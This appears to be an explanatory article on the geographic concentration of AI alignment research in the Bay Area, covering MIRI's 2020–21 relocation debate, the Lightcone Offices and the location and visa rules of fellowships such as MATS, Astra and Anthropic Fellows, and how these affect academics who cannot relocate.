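# Bay Area Concentration of Alignment Research and the Academics Who Cannot Relocate

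## How alignment research came to centre on Berkeley and San Francisco

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and ordinary unreliability.

Many alignment researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley and Oakland. Several of the best-known alignment organisations have their offices there, as do OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Researchers share some of what they learn in conversation and private drafts months before it appears in a paper, and some of it is never published. Critics say this shuts out capable people who cannot move to California. Defenders answer that working close together speeds research and protects sensitive information.

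### From one institute to a hub

The oldest alignment organisation in the Bay Area, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *The SF Bay Area* (Ruby, 2020), a short history on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, dates its move to the region to February 2005. It quotes the announcement, in which the institute said it wanted better contact with donors and hoped to "cultivate team members and additional collaborators". There were hardly any alignment researchers for it to join in 2005.

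Other organisations later moved to the Bay Area for their own reasons. The charity evaluator GiveWell finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. Its staff later built Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which became the field's largest philanthropic funder. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours decided in May 2016 to move from Britain. Its staff spent that summer in the Bay Area and planned to complete the move by October, but they did not have visas for the whole team until April 2017. They moved back to the UK in 2019.

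A social community grew up alongside the offices. Its members, who called themselves rationalists, had met largely through LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk that Yudkowsky started. Many had also attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley. By 2017 some of them were trying to live on the same street. Ruby reproduces a notice from that July in which the blogger Scott Alexander looked for like-minded tenants for a three-bedroom house on Ward Street, at $4,100 a month, so that as many people as possible could live near each other. In the same year CFAR reported that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". But the measure was CFAR's own, and participants chose whether to move, so those who moved may already have had better prospects in the field.

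OpenAI then started in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that protesters rallied against the AI race in March 2026 outside Anthropic's office, a few blocks from Market Street in central San Francisco. The companies brought salaried alignment jobs and access to the internals of their models, which outsiders could not study. Former company staff also founded research groups, as when Paul Christiano left OpenAI and set up the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. One of its teams became METR, which tests whether AI models could copy themselves and operate without human help. Some organisations in this field are based outside California. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* places METR in Berkeley but Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, in London.

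Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* gives the standard explanation for why digital industries concentrate in a few places. Firms go where specialised workers already are, ideas spread faster among neighbours, and large platforms draw in more activity. The article also cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that most disruptive technologies of the past twenty years stayed highly concentrated where they began. This evidence concerns commercial technology, but the mechanism carries over well enough to alignment research, which runs partly on donations. Each person who moves to the Bay Area makes the next person's move more sensible, even if the first arrivals chose it for reasons (mostly donors) that no longer matter much. The concentration also makes it hard for any one organisation to leave, as MIRI found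 when it looked for a new home in 2020 and 2021.

### Where alignment researchers work now

The widely circulated claim that 45 per cent of alignment researchers are in the Bay Area comes from an aggregator site, not a survey or register. Nobody appears to have published a count by city that could confirm or correct it.

The closest thing to a census is a project that MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, commissioned in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026), by the contractor who did the work, describes finding every organisation active in AI safety and establishing or estimating its headcount and annual spending. According to the notes, such counts are rough because the same person may hold posts at four organisations, and some organisations spend only a fraction of their effort on AI. Public information can also be limited. Safe Superintelligence,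 a company with an estimated 50 employees and about $3 billion in funding, had published little beyond a 217-word statement. The contractor expected MATS to release a formal report later in the year. Headcounts by organisation would still not show how many people work in each city, since a large employer can have offices in several.

Job advertisements measure this concentration more directly. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* filtered the 80,000 Hours job board by city and found 61 of 112 AI safety and policy roles (54 per cent) in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. The count is undated, probably some years old, and mixes policy posts with research. It may well overstate the share of people already working in San Francisco, because vacancies cluster where employers are growing. Brookings found that nearly a quarter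 of all US generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area. If both figures are roughly right, alignment jobs are more geographically concentrated than jobs in the wider AI industry.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers a much larger set of postings from the same board, sorting three years of AI safety and security advertisements by employer but not by city. Anthropic posted 253 of them and all universities together posted 229, but Anthropic was often hiring software engineers and security staff. Among postings that called for research skills, universities had 196 and Anthropic had roughly 99.

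Other measures show a much more dispersed field. Effective altruism has supplied alignment research with many of its staff and much of its money, though most effective altruists are not alignment researchers. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 6.7 per cent of respondents lived in London and 5.7 per cent in the Bay Area, and most lived outside the major hubs. Publications are more scattered still. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, American institutions contributed to 21 per cent of English-language AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese institutions to 12 per cent. Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, led all organisations with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University, in Beijing, with 588. Stanford and Berkeley, the Bay Area's two big research universities, had 445 and 412, so together they contributed to at most 7 per cent of the American total.

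These figures conflict less than they seem to. The Observatory defines safety broadly enough that a paper on making an image classifier robust can count, and much of that work has little to do with the questions MIRI or METR study. Under narrower definitions, more of the field appears to be in California. The Bay Area probably offers more alignment jobs than any other single place, but its share of the researchers is unknown.

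### What residence gives

Researchers anywhere can read the published papers, nearly all of which are free online. But an alignment result often starts as a conversation, becomes a shared document that a dozen colleagues comment on, and is made public some months later if the author thinks it worth the trouble. Researchers in the Bay Area see the draft while its questions are still open. They can also ask at lunch why an experiment failed, which matters because few people write up their failures.

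Direct evidence for this is thin and mostly anecdotal. Ruby quotes a forum commenter's impression that talk in person "has far outstripped the pace of what's publicly available". The commenter's example was CFAR's workshops, so the remark says more about the community's habits around 2017 than about alignment results. When Zurek joined a fellowship in January 2026, Zurek expected to find plenty of published material on which skills the field lacked, but found that the important insights were unwritten or in private documents that organisers shared at conferences. This knowledge concerns careers and hiring, and people who live elsewhere can fly to conferences, but Zurek's experience does suggest how much a person can miss by reading alone.

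News of jobs travels in a similar way. Zurek warns that employers in the field fill many positions in closed rounds, without advertising them publicly. Only people who already know the employer hear about these rounds. Grants can also depend on personal connections when a funder asks a trusted colleague about an applicant the funder has never met.

Introductions may matter most at the start of a career. Ryan Kidd heads MATS, a programme that accepts about 15 per cent of applicants. He has said that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub, and hope to find a mentor there. A hub is a city where enough alignment researchers live and work that they meet without planning to. Kidd was defending the value of MATS, so he had reason to make the alternative look bleak.

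Some of the exchange is entirely casual. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (October 2026) reported on a picnic where people from AI start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups traded ideas for preventing an AI catastrophe. A resident needed only a free afternoon to attend, while a professor in São Paulo would have needed a visa and a long flight.

Living in Berkeley or San Francisco improves a researcher's odds of seeing early drafts and getting useful introductions, though nobody has measured by how much, and it does not guarantee either. One complaint Ruby collected is that newcomers arrive hoping for a community and find a "tiny number of well-connected people" whose time everybody wants.

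### Who finds it hard to move

Four groups come up again and again in arguments about the hub, and one person can belong to all of them.

Academics with permanent university posts cannot take their tenure to a non-profit in Berkeley. A professor who resigns gives up a position that is very hard to regain and leaves doctoral students behind.

Researchers with families often face the two-body problem, the difficulty of finding suitable jobs for both partners in one place. Schools, ageing parents and Bay Area rents also make it harder to move.

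People who are not US nationals need permission to come, usually a J-1 or H-1B visa. The J-1 is for exchange visitors, such as visiting researchers, and requires an approved sponsor. The H-1B is a work visa for specialists, and an employer must apply for it.

Scholars in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia) face the same visa rules but have less money for travel and fewer colleagues who could introduce them. About 7 per cent of respondents to the effective altruism survey lived in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

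### Two claims and two replies

People who object to the concentration tend to run two complaints together. The unfairness claim is that the concentration wrongs capable researchers by denying them a fair chance to take part. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. A person's chance to do alignment research, and to have others in the field take it seriously, depends to a large degree on being in the Bay Area.
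2. Some capable people cannot move there, or could do so only at a cost nobody should expect them to bear, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.
3. Those who run and fund the field could loosen this dependence at a reasonable price.
4. People who hand out opportunities of this kind owe capable candidates a fair chance at them, at least where the price is reasonable.

The lost-talent claim is that the concentration harms the field by losing people whose work it needs. It shares the premise that taking part depends on location, and adds these:

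1. Some of the people who stay away could do work that the field needs and that nobody already in the hub would do in their place.
2. Because they stay away they do less of it, or do it without the feedback that would make it useful, or do it well and go unread.
3. The loss is greater than whatever the field gains from having everyone else close together.

Concentration can be unfair to researchers without depriving the field of talent, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an equally good mathematician in Oakland replaces every mathematician in Nairobi who cannot get a visa. The field has lost nothing, but the mathematicians in Nairobi may still have a grievance. Or suppose a brilliant professor in Zurich could easily move but prefers not to. Nobody has wronged the professor, but the field goes without the work. The remedies also differ. A funder worried about lost talent might pay to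 relocate a few exceptional people, which would do very little for everyone else who had no fair chance.

Defenders of the hub reply that it speeds up research. They argue that co-location, or working in the same building or neighbourhood, helps researchers catch each other's mistakes sooner, drop bad ideas earlier and form new teams more easily. If AI systems are improving quickly, a year's delay in learning how to align them could do great harm to everyone, including the people excluded from the work. On this view, a more dispersed field would be fairer but worse overall. The argument holds only if co-location produces a sizeable gain and that gain requires a single hub. Several smaller hubs, in London for instance, would also let researchers work side by side.

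The other reply is that some alignment findings should be kept secret because they could help somebody build a more powerful system, or help a system evade the tests meant to catch it. Researchers who hold such findings want to share them with a few people they trust, preferably aloud, because a document sent to thirty universities can leak from any of them. Including remote researchers would mean writing more down and trusting more strangers. This justifies the concentration only if the findings are dangerous enough to withhold and physical proximity protects them better than access controls and encrypted calls would.

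## MIRI's search for a new home in 2020 and 2021

When the COVID-19 pandemic shut down much of California in March 2020, MIRI's staff lost the use of their Berkeley office. Many researchers left for the countryside and spent the year living and working in quarantine groups with several colleagues. By December they wanted to keep much of the arrangement. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "surprisingly large benefits" from living together somewhere quiet. Research felt faster because staff got feedback sooner and dropped ideas that weren't working more quickly.

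The biggest idea they dropped was a mostly secret research programme from 2017 that looked for ways to build AI that would be easier to align than systems based on current machine learning. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, judged that it had "largely failed". Giving up on a failing programme early is useful, but the results had already disappointed MIRI in December 2019, before anybody left Berkeley, so moving to the countryside may explain only part of the decision. Still, the quarantine groups suggest that a team can have the benefits of co-location without a hub around it.

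Staff had other reasons to consider leaving. They were unhappy with the Bay Area's housing crisis and "other governance failures", and worried about unlikely but severe turns for the worse. Many had already moved out, which made a permanent move easier. They had also noticed that short research retreats produced an unusual number of good conversations, and hoped a permanent site could do the same every day. Even the temporary arrangement was expensive. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, against a forecast of $6.8 million, and attributed most of the difference to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus.

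### From Toronto to Peekskill

The wider rationalist community was also debating where to live. In September 2020, a MIRI employee who posts as mingyuan published *The rationalist community's location problem*, which invited readers to suggest a better home for the community. By November, MIRI's main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston.

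The list had changed by May 2021, when a member of staff asked the public for advice in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021). The author wrote that MIRI was moving "with high probability" and would probably choose a place within six weeks. Staff had spent hundreds of hours cutting long lists down to 30 promising parts of the United States. Two towns led because MIRI had found possible campuses near them: Bellingham, Washington, which has about 90,000 people and lies between Seattle and Vancouver, and Peekskill, New York, which has about 24,000 and is a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI was still considering Austin, Reno and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had found no suitable property in any of them. The author gave a 50 per cent chance to a site like Bellingham or Peekskill and 50 per cent to ordinary offices in a city like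 Reno, and so assigned no probability to staying in Berkeley.

MIRI cared most about whether researchers would think well in the new location. It wanted somewhere calm, safe and close to nature, with at least 20 acres to build on and preferably more than 50. It also wanted neighbours who wouldn't regard trying to save the world as silly. Staff had to be able to live there happily, which meant affordable housing, a walkable town, stable politics and a relaxed, LGBTQ-friendly culture. For its social criteria, MIRI hoped to recruit local people and wanted good jobs for its employees' partners. It also wanted collaborators and possible recruits to be able to visit easily, which favoured places near the Bay Area with a major airport.

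Staff had named ease of immigration as a factor earlier in the debate, but the May 2021 criteria do not include it. A recruit from abroad would need to be able to live in the country, not just visit.

### The case for staying

In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), mingyuan argued that both MIRI and the community should stay in the Bay Area. The post gave a personal view, and mingyuan admitted to disliking life there more than most residents did.

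The argument rested on the number of people already in the region. A count of shared houses led mingyuan to estimate that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. There were about 30 such houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, with perhaps five people in each, and roughly half the community lived in these houses. Nearly 300 people had bought tickets for the 2019 winter solstice celebration, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude. Only some of these rationalists did alignment research.

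A community of that size made it easy to change jobs. Both mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who relaunched the LessWrong forum, had worked for four organisations without leaving the area. Chance connections also helped, and Habryka thought the relaunch would have been very unlikely without a friendship with another forum user, Vaniver. People also worked better, mingyuan thought, when they had good relationships with friends and partners. A programmer who left an alignment job in the Bay Area could find another employer without losing a social circle. In a remote town with nothing but MIRI in it, mingyuan feared, people would be afraid to quit because they would lose their social circle along with the job.

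When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, a pool in the hundreds, they could think of only five who might go with MIRI to rural New Hampshire. They were guessing on other people's behalf, and about the most isolated option on the list. Their count also left out anyone who had never joined the Berkeley community but might have joined one near Boston or Toronto.

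Part of the trouble is that each person's choice depends on everyone else's. Suppose 400 people would all prefer Oxford to Berkeley if the others came too, but would prefer Berkeley to being in Oxford without them. Each waits for the rest, and nobody goes. This is close to the position of mingyuan, who would probably have moved everybody to Oxford if given a magic wand. One reader of the MIRI post put the chance of moving to Austin or the New York area at 80 per cent if a hub began to form there. For the smaller places, the reader said only that the chance was more than 50 per cent and depended more heavily on a community forming.

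Agreeing on a destination was no easier. To compare the candidates, mingyuan built a public spreadsheet of nearly 1,500 cells and asked readers to help fill it in. Some people wanted cheap housing and others wanted high salaries, which are seldom found in the same place. Some would rather live with wildfires than with winter. Another commenter observed that people tended to argue for their favourite city as though everyone else would move there too.

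A move abroad would also have required visas. The opening post had counted strict immigration laws against countries such as Switzerland, and mingyuan worried that Americans would be unable to follow MIRI to Canada. The United States is also hard to enter, as mingyuan acknowledged when apologizing for the "US-centric viewpoint", but much of the community was already there. Immigration law therefore helps keep the hub where it is, because it stops some foreigners from joining and gives people already in the country a reason not to leave.

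### Who would be left out

One commenter, writing personally and not for Open Philanthropy, thought the two campus sites, Bellingham and Peekskill, were too far from big cities for MIRI to hire well. The commenter thought people with working partners would be the most likely to stay away, because two suitable jobs are much easier to find in a large metropolitan area, but acknowledged that remote work might be easing the problem. A student from Bellingham, whose partner was an AI safety researcher, praised the town at length but said its biggest drawback was the shortage of jobs, along with low pay.

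Peekskill might have worked for couples, who could live in New York City while one partner commuted to the campus on a nearly empty train. But someone who had lived in that part of the state replied that an hour or so to Grand Central really means up to two and a half hours to the final destination.

The objection supports any large city, such as London or New York, as much as the Bay Area. It also concerns couples who are willing to move. A professor in Zurich whose partner has a good job there faces much the same difficulty whether MIRI is in Berkeley or Bellingham.

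The debate also touched on whether the field was missing anyone. A long reply to mingyuan, evidently by Vaniver, reported an impression that most good people "are already in the US or could get here". If this is true, it weakens the lost-talent claim, at least with regard to visas. But Vaniver did not fully trust the impression, because it came from someone who mainly knew people already in the US.

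Vaniver gave the example of LessWrong's core team, where about two of the six members were American and the rest held visas. Vaniver couldn't say what this showed. It might mean that getting people into the United States is not so hard. Or, if MIRI had always been in Oxford, more people of the same kind might have gathered there and LessWrong might have had a stronger team.

The team's make-up cannot settle the question, because it doesn't show who failed to get in. Four foreign colleagues might be four of the five who tried to come, or four of forty. Others may never have tried. People in the hub mostly learn how good someone is by working or talking with them, so they probably know least about the people who are absent. Organisations could get better evidence by recording how many candidates turn down a job or drop out of an application because of its location, though this would miss people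 who never applied because the advertisement said "Berkeley".

### Concentration for work, dispersion for recruitment

Vaniver also gave a reason why the debate was so hard to settle. Having every organisation in one place would be best for getting work done, but recruitment would benefit most from a healthy community near every major university and in every technology centre. A student in Pittsburgh or Warsaw is more likely to take an interest in the field if somebody nearby already works in it, and each person who leaves for Berkeley makes that a little less likely. Vaniver thought that communities in New York, Boston and Seattle might have been stronger without this drain. Dispersion would also help if it led organisations to communicate in the open through lasting documents that newcomers could learn from.

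The relaunch of LessWrong, which mingyuan had cited in favor of the hub, supports both sides of the argument. Vaniver did the groundwork while living in Austin, flying out for reunions and solstice celebrations, and suspected that living away from the hub was part of the reason for still caring about the forum. Habryka committed to the project around the end of 2016, apparently at a New Year's party, a few months after Vaniver moved to the Bay Area. Living in the same city made the planning easier, though Vaniver was unsure whether video calls would have worked as well.

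As mingyuan pointed out, capable people keep arriving in Berkeley for technology jobs or to study at the university, and some of them join the community. But a hub that draws on new arrivals will mostly find people who were able to come. An organisation that moves to Berkeley benefits from its neighbours straight away, while one that stays in Warsaw to encourage local students pays for recruits who may work for somebody else. So organisations left to themselves will probably concentrate more than is good for the field as a whole.

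Vaniver put the chance that MIRI would stay at over 50 per cent, but worried that the community was wasting its best opportunity for a coordinated move. If life in the Bay Area got worse, a later move might be harder to organise. However, 80,000 Hours had already left for London and seemed to be doing well, so perhaps organisations could move one at a time to existing hubs.

### The decision, and MIRI's rules now

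On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to move arose. The main reason was uncertainty about strategy. MIRI had abandoned its largest research programme and did not know what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years, so it did not want to pay the large up-front cost of moving. The favourite sites had also lost some of their appeal. Bellingham seemed too isolated and too dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

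Borgeson had read the public comments and called them important, but the announcement did not mention working partners or how few people would follow. Its only hint of the hub's pull was a worry about isolation. An organisation with a settled plan might well have moved. Still, this kind of uncertainty favours staying put. Alignment organisations change direction often, so if each waits until it knows what it will be doing in five years, few will ever leave.

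In MIRI's case, the caution looks wise in hindsight. In *April 2024 newsletter*, Stewart (2024) explained that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most capable AI systems. MIRI now concentrates on communications and AI governance, and a research campus in a forest would not have suited that work well.

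Borgeson also announced that MIRI would spend the following year or so experimenting with less emphasis on Berkeley, with some staff living and working elsewhere. Its location rules now vary by job. At the end of 2025, MIRI advertised communications jobs that could be done remotely, in Berkeley or as a mixture of the two. The technical governance team, which studies how regulation and international agreements could work in practice, is more closely tied to the office. Two advertisements from 2026, *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* and *Technical Governance Researcher*, list the post as in-office in Berkeley. For a role on the same team that involves briefing government offices, MIRI prefers someone in Washington, DC, and says it can potentially sponsor visas for "particularly promising candidates".

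The team has been more flexible about short appointments. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship in early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley, with flights and housing provided, and then work remotely by default. Anyone who already lived nearby could use the office throughout. But the fellowship required 40 hours a week, which few professors could manage during term.

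## Berkeley's shared offices and fellowships, and what they ask of a visiting academic

In August 2021, two months after MIRI decided to stay in the Bay Area, Lightcone, the team behind the LessWrong forum, opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. It became known as the Lightcone Offices. Lightcone wanted to find out quickly whether anyone would use such a place, so it rented furnished rooms from WeWork and had the office running within three weeks. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used it before it closed in March 2023, including guests and people who came only for parties. Three organisations, including the research non-profit FAR, had their main office there, and MATS fellows came for two and a half months at a time.

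Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. Including an estimated $75,000 a year of Lightcone staff time, the total was roughly $116,000 a month. Lightcone thought it was paying about one and a half times the rent it needed to, partly because it wanted to be able to leave at short notice.

### Why Lightcone closed its office

The founders closed the office mainly because of doubts about the community around it, and cost played little part. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had assumed that this community was more or less on the right track, so that helping it grow would do good. By January 2023 he doubted this. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed two months earlier. Its charitable fund had paid for some of Lightcone's work. Habryka regarded FTX as an extreme case of habits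 he saw throughout the community, including a loose attitude to honesty. He also thought that people worried about AI had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably sped up the technology they feared. He could no longer justify work that would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

People usually defend the hub by saying it speeds up research. If Habryka was right, the world would be better off getting some of that research later or not at all, though he said he was far from certain of this.

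His colleague Ben Pace criticised the office itself. He thought people did little to help each other grow, and that few new projects came out of collaborations there except between people who already had a long history. He named some exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks. This was one organiser's impression, written while he was explaining a closure, but it is some evidence against the belief that sharing an office reliably produces new teams. Pace had also just interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, and came away more hopeful because they told him of benefits he hadn't known about.

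Both founders had misgivings about how they decided whom to admit. Lightcone invited people whose work it respected, but over the last year Pace had mostly relied on whether somebody was in good standing with the wider community, which could mean having a major funder or a widely read organisation. He had come to think that many of the people admitted this way had done no great work. Habryka had given in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward socially, which he later called "probably a terrible mistake". He also worried about being left out of important inner circles himself, which suggests that a lecturer visiting from abroad might struggle to be included.

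Several researchers had told Habryka that they thought better after getting away from Berkeley. He didn't know whether their work bore this out.

### Constellation's Visiting Fellowship

Constellation, a non-profit research centre founded in Berkeley at around the same time, is still open. Its *Visiting Fellowship* is the closest of its programmes to a university research visit. Fellows bring their own projects, keep their own hours and have no compulsory activities. Constellation pays for their travel and their housing in Berkeley, and provides lunch and dinner on weekdays. It takes a new group every quarter.

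Fellows stay for three to six months and are expected to be in the building at least three days a week on average. They cannot take part remotely. They can arrive late or leave early if they are there for most of the programme, and they can come back, up to a total of six months in any two years.

That limit should hardly trouble an academic, since a professor who came for three months every summer would never exceed it. The minimum stay is harder to meet. Constellation's first visiting programme, in early 2024, lasted just under eight weeks and had flexible start and end dates. A three-month stay takes up nearly all of a professor's summer, whereas eight weeks leaves some time for family and doctoral students.

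The fellowship pays no stipend, which is workable for someone on a paid sabbatical but difficult for someone on unpaid leave. Constellation invites applicants to mention if money is a barrier, and says it may arrange a paid residency or help them find funding.

The eligibility rule may put off more academics than any of this. Constellation wants people who work full-time on AI safety or something closely related. A professor who writes one alignment paper and two database theory papers a year doesn't clearly qualify, although Constellation encourages anyone unsure to apply.

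Some professors do come to Constellation. It quotes Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, as saying that he had always wanted to belong to a team of very clever people doing something meaningful, and that only Constellation had felt like one. The centre also offers short visits to "select individuals", which would fit a university calendar much better than a longer stay, but an academic who knows no one there may find it hard to be selected.

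### Three programmes with mentors

The better-known fellowships, including MATS, Constellation's Astra Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows Program, pair each fellow with an experienced researcher. They mainly attract people who are starting out or changing fields, but none of them bars professors.

| Programme | Time | Place | Remote work | Help with visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellowship | 3–6 months, at least 3 days a week on average | Berkeley | No | Guidance |
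| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week (sometimes 20) | Berkeley or London | Case by case | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London |
| Astra, September 2026 to February 2027 | Full-time | Berkeley, or London for fellows based in the UK | In rare cases | J-1, and some routes for foreign students already in the US |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months, 40 hours a week | Berkeley or London | Yes, within the US, UK or Canada | None |

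According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter programme runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and pays $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals. Applicants who have trouble getting a US visa can probably work from the London office instead. But MATS gives no visa support for London, so this option helps only people who already have the right to be in Britain or can arrange it themselves.

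MATS will reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week for "exceptionally strong candidates" with serious obligations elsewhere. Fellows who need a J-1 visa can work part-time only remotely or from Britain, not in Berkeley. A lecturer with an American passport may therefore be able to work part-time in Berkeley when an equally good lecturer with the same teaching load who needs the visa cannot.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* pays fellows $8,400 a month. Fellows work in person in Berkeley, and those who live in Britain can use the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Applicants need at least two references, and Constellation encourages them to include one from someone in its network "when possible".

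Anthropic's fellowship has the strictest rule on the right to work, although it is the most flexible about location. Fellows in the groups starting in May and July 2026 could work remotely from anywhere in the United States, Britain or Canada, provided they had permission to work full-time in the country where they were based. Anthropic did not sponsor visas for fellows, but it does for permanent staff and keeps an immigration lawyer to help. It may consider four months too short to justify the paperwork, though MATS provides J-1 visas for a twelve-week programme.

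### Four applicants

Suppose an American computer scientist teaches from mid-January to early May and has no classes in the autumn. The winter MATS programme falls almost entirely within term. The professor would need no visa and could ask to do 20 hours a week, but would have to be an exceptional candidate. Unless a mentor agreed to remote work, the professor would also have to be in Berkeley, away from the students. Astra fits until January, then overlaps with teaching for several weeks. A summer or autumn at Constellation fits completely, as does an Anthropic fellowship that starts in July, which the professor could do from home.

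A visiting professor has plenty of options if their work is close enough to AI safety and they don't mind being a fellow. At Anthropic, mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them, which may seem odd to someone who has run a laboratory for fifteen years. A professor who teaches in both terms can come only in the summer.

A parent in Chicago might have an American passport, two children at school and a partner with a good job in the city. This parent, too, could do Anthropic's fellowship from home. MATS mentions family as a reason for remote participation, though the decision depends mainly on the mentor. Astra would need to make one of its rare exceptions.

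The Visiting Fellowship requires an average of three days a week for thirteen weeks. That makes 39 days, which somebody working five days a week could complete in about eight weeks. If Constellation allowed this, the parent could alternate between two weeks in Berkeley and one week at home. Constellation might not allow it, since the fellowship is meant for people to spend time around the office. It also promises to pay for travel to and from the programme, but that probably doesn't cover repeated flights home. Eight weeks away is also a lot to ask of the partner who stays behind.

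A Brazilian lecturer in Recife has fewer choices. Anthropic's programme requires permission to work in one of its three countries. MATS would provide a J-1 visa for Berkeley, but the lecturer would have to work full-time and ask for leave, because Brazilian universities usually resume teaching in late February or March, halfway through the winter programme. The lecturer could ask MATS for a remote place at 20 hours a week, but that requires two exceptions. Astra offers help with a J-1 visa and a good stipend, but requires about six months away. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship offers visa guidance but no pay, so it depends on whether the university in Recife will keep paying the lecturer's salary during the stay in California.

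A Kenyan postdoc in Nairobi with no teaching would have more trouble getting a visa than finding time. Twelve weeks of full-time research in Berkeley might suit the postdoc very well, and MATS would provide the visa paperwork, flight and housing, but the US government might still refuse the visa. The postdoc would then need a British visa to use the London office. Anthropic's programme is also closed to the postdoc, and moving to a post at a British university might not change that, because a visa tied to one employer may not allow full-time work elsewhere.

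References are the postdoc's other difficulty. MATS asks for two referees and states no preference about who they are. Astra encourages but does not require a reference from someone in Constellation's network. An applicant who did a summer project with a Berkeley researcher can easily supply one, but someone whose referees are two professors in Nairobi probably can't.

### Why the organisers want people in the room

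Constellation refuses remote fellows because it considers working in person with more than 100 researchers one of the main benefits of coming. MATS likewise describes daily contact with other fellows and the surrounding community as a core part of the programme. On this view, a remote fellowship at Constellation would make little sense, since the fellows already have projects and jobs but lack access to the building.

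But the organisers disagree about how much presence matters. Constellation recruits the Anthropic fellows and runs their Berkeley workspace. It also handles enquiries for OpenAI's safety fellowship. OpenAI (2026) announced that this programme would run from September 2026 and that fellows could work either at Constellation or remotely.

Most of the evidence that working in person helps comes from people who enjoyed it. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* quotes Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. The scenario they began there became *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast of how advanced AI might develop, and they later founded an organisation together. Pace rarely saw new partnerships of this kind at the Lightcone Offices. But Kokotajlo was an Astra mentor, so the programme may have introduced them by matching fellows to mentors, which it could also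 do by email. It is harder to tell what they gained from then sharing an office.

The job figures are also high. Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first group now work full-time in AI safety, and MATS reports 75 per cent for everyone who took part before 2026, counting work on alignment, transparency and security. Both programmes choose capable people who badly want such jobs, so much of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic, which lets fellows work remotely, reports that over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the programme and over 35 per cent later joined the company. None of these figures is broken down by whether people came to the office or worked from home.

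MATS and Anthropic could make that comparison because both have been able to take remote fellows. It would be better evidence than testimonials, though imperfect. MATS prefers fellows to attend in person, so its remote fellows may be unusually strong or unusually busy.

### Known people are cheaper to vet

A second argument for the hub is that it makes choosing colleagues easier. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair said that when he was choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. He had to vet an unknown applicant, who was "literally a random person from the internet."

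To judge a stranger, an organiser has to read their work, set a test, interview them and ring a referee whose standards may also be unknown. The organiser already knows how a friend of five years reasons and whether they finish things. Saying yes to the friend takes much less effort, so a small team short of time may never get round to the stranger, even if nobody on it dislikes outsiders.

The problem is bigger at larger programmes. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, repeats an estimate that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. Language models also let anyone submit fluent prose, which makes written applications less informative and a trusted colleague's recommendation more valuable. MATS forbids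 applicants to use language models except where a test allows it.

Tests are an alternative. MATS gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advance in its empirical track may face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Astra also uses a coding test and work tests. A postdoc in Nairobi can take these as easily as a graduate in Oakland. Large programmes can spread the work of designing them over thousands of people, which Altair could not do when hiring for one small team. His argument is therefore strongest for small organisations and informal collaborations, which may do much of the field's hiring.

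Tests suit junior applicants better than senior ones. A full professor may well refuse to spend five hours on a coding exercise, and doesn't need to, because twenty years of their papers are public. Vetting such people should already be easy. If organisers still find it hard, it is probably because they don't read the journals the professor publishes in or know anyone who could interpret the record for them.

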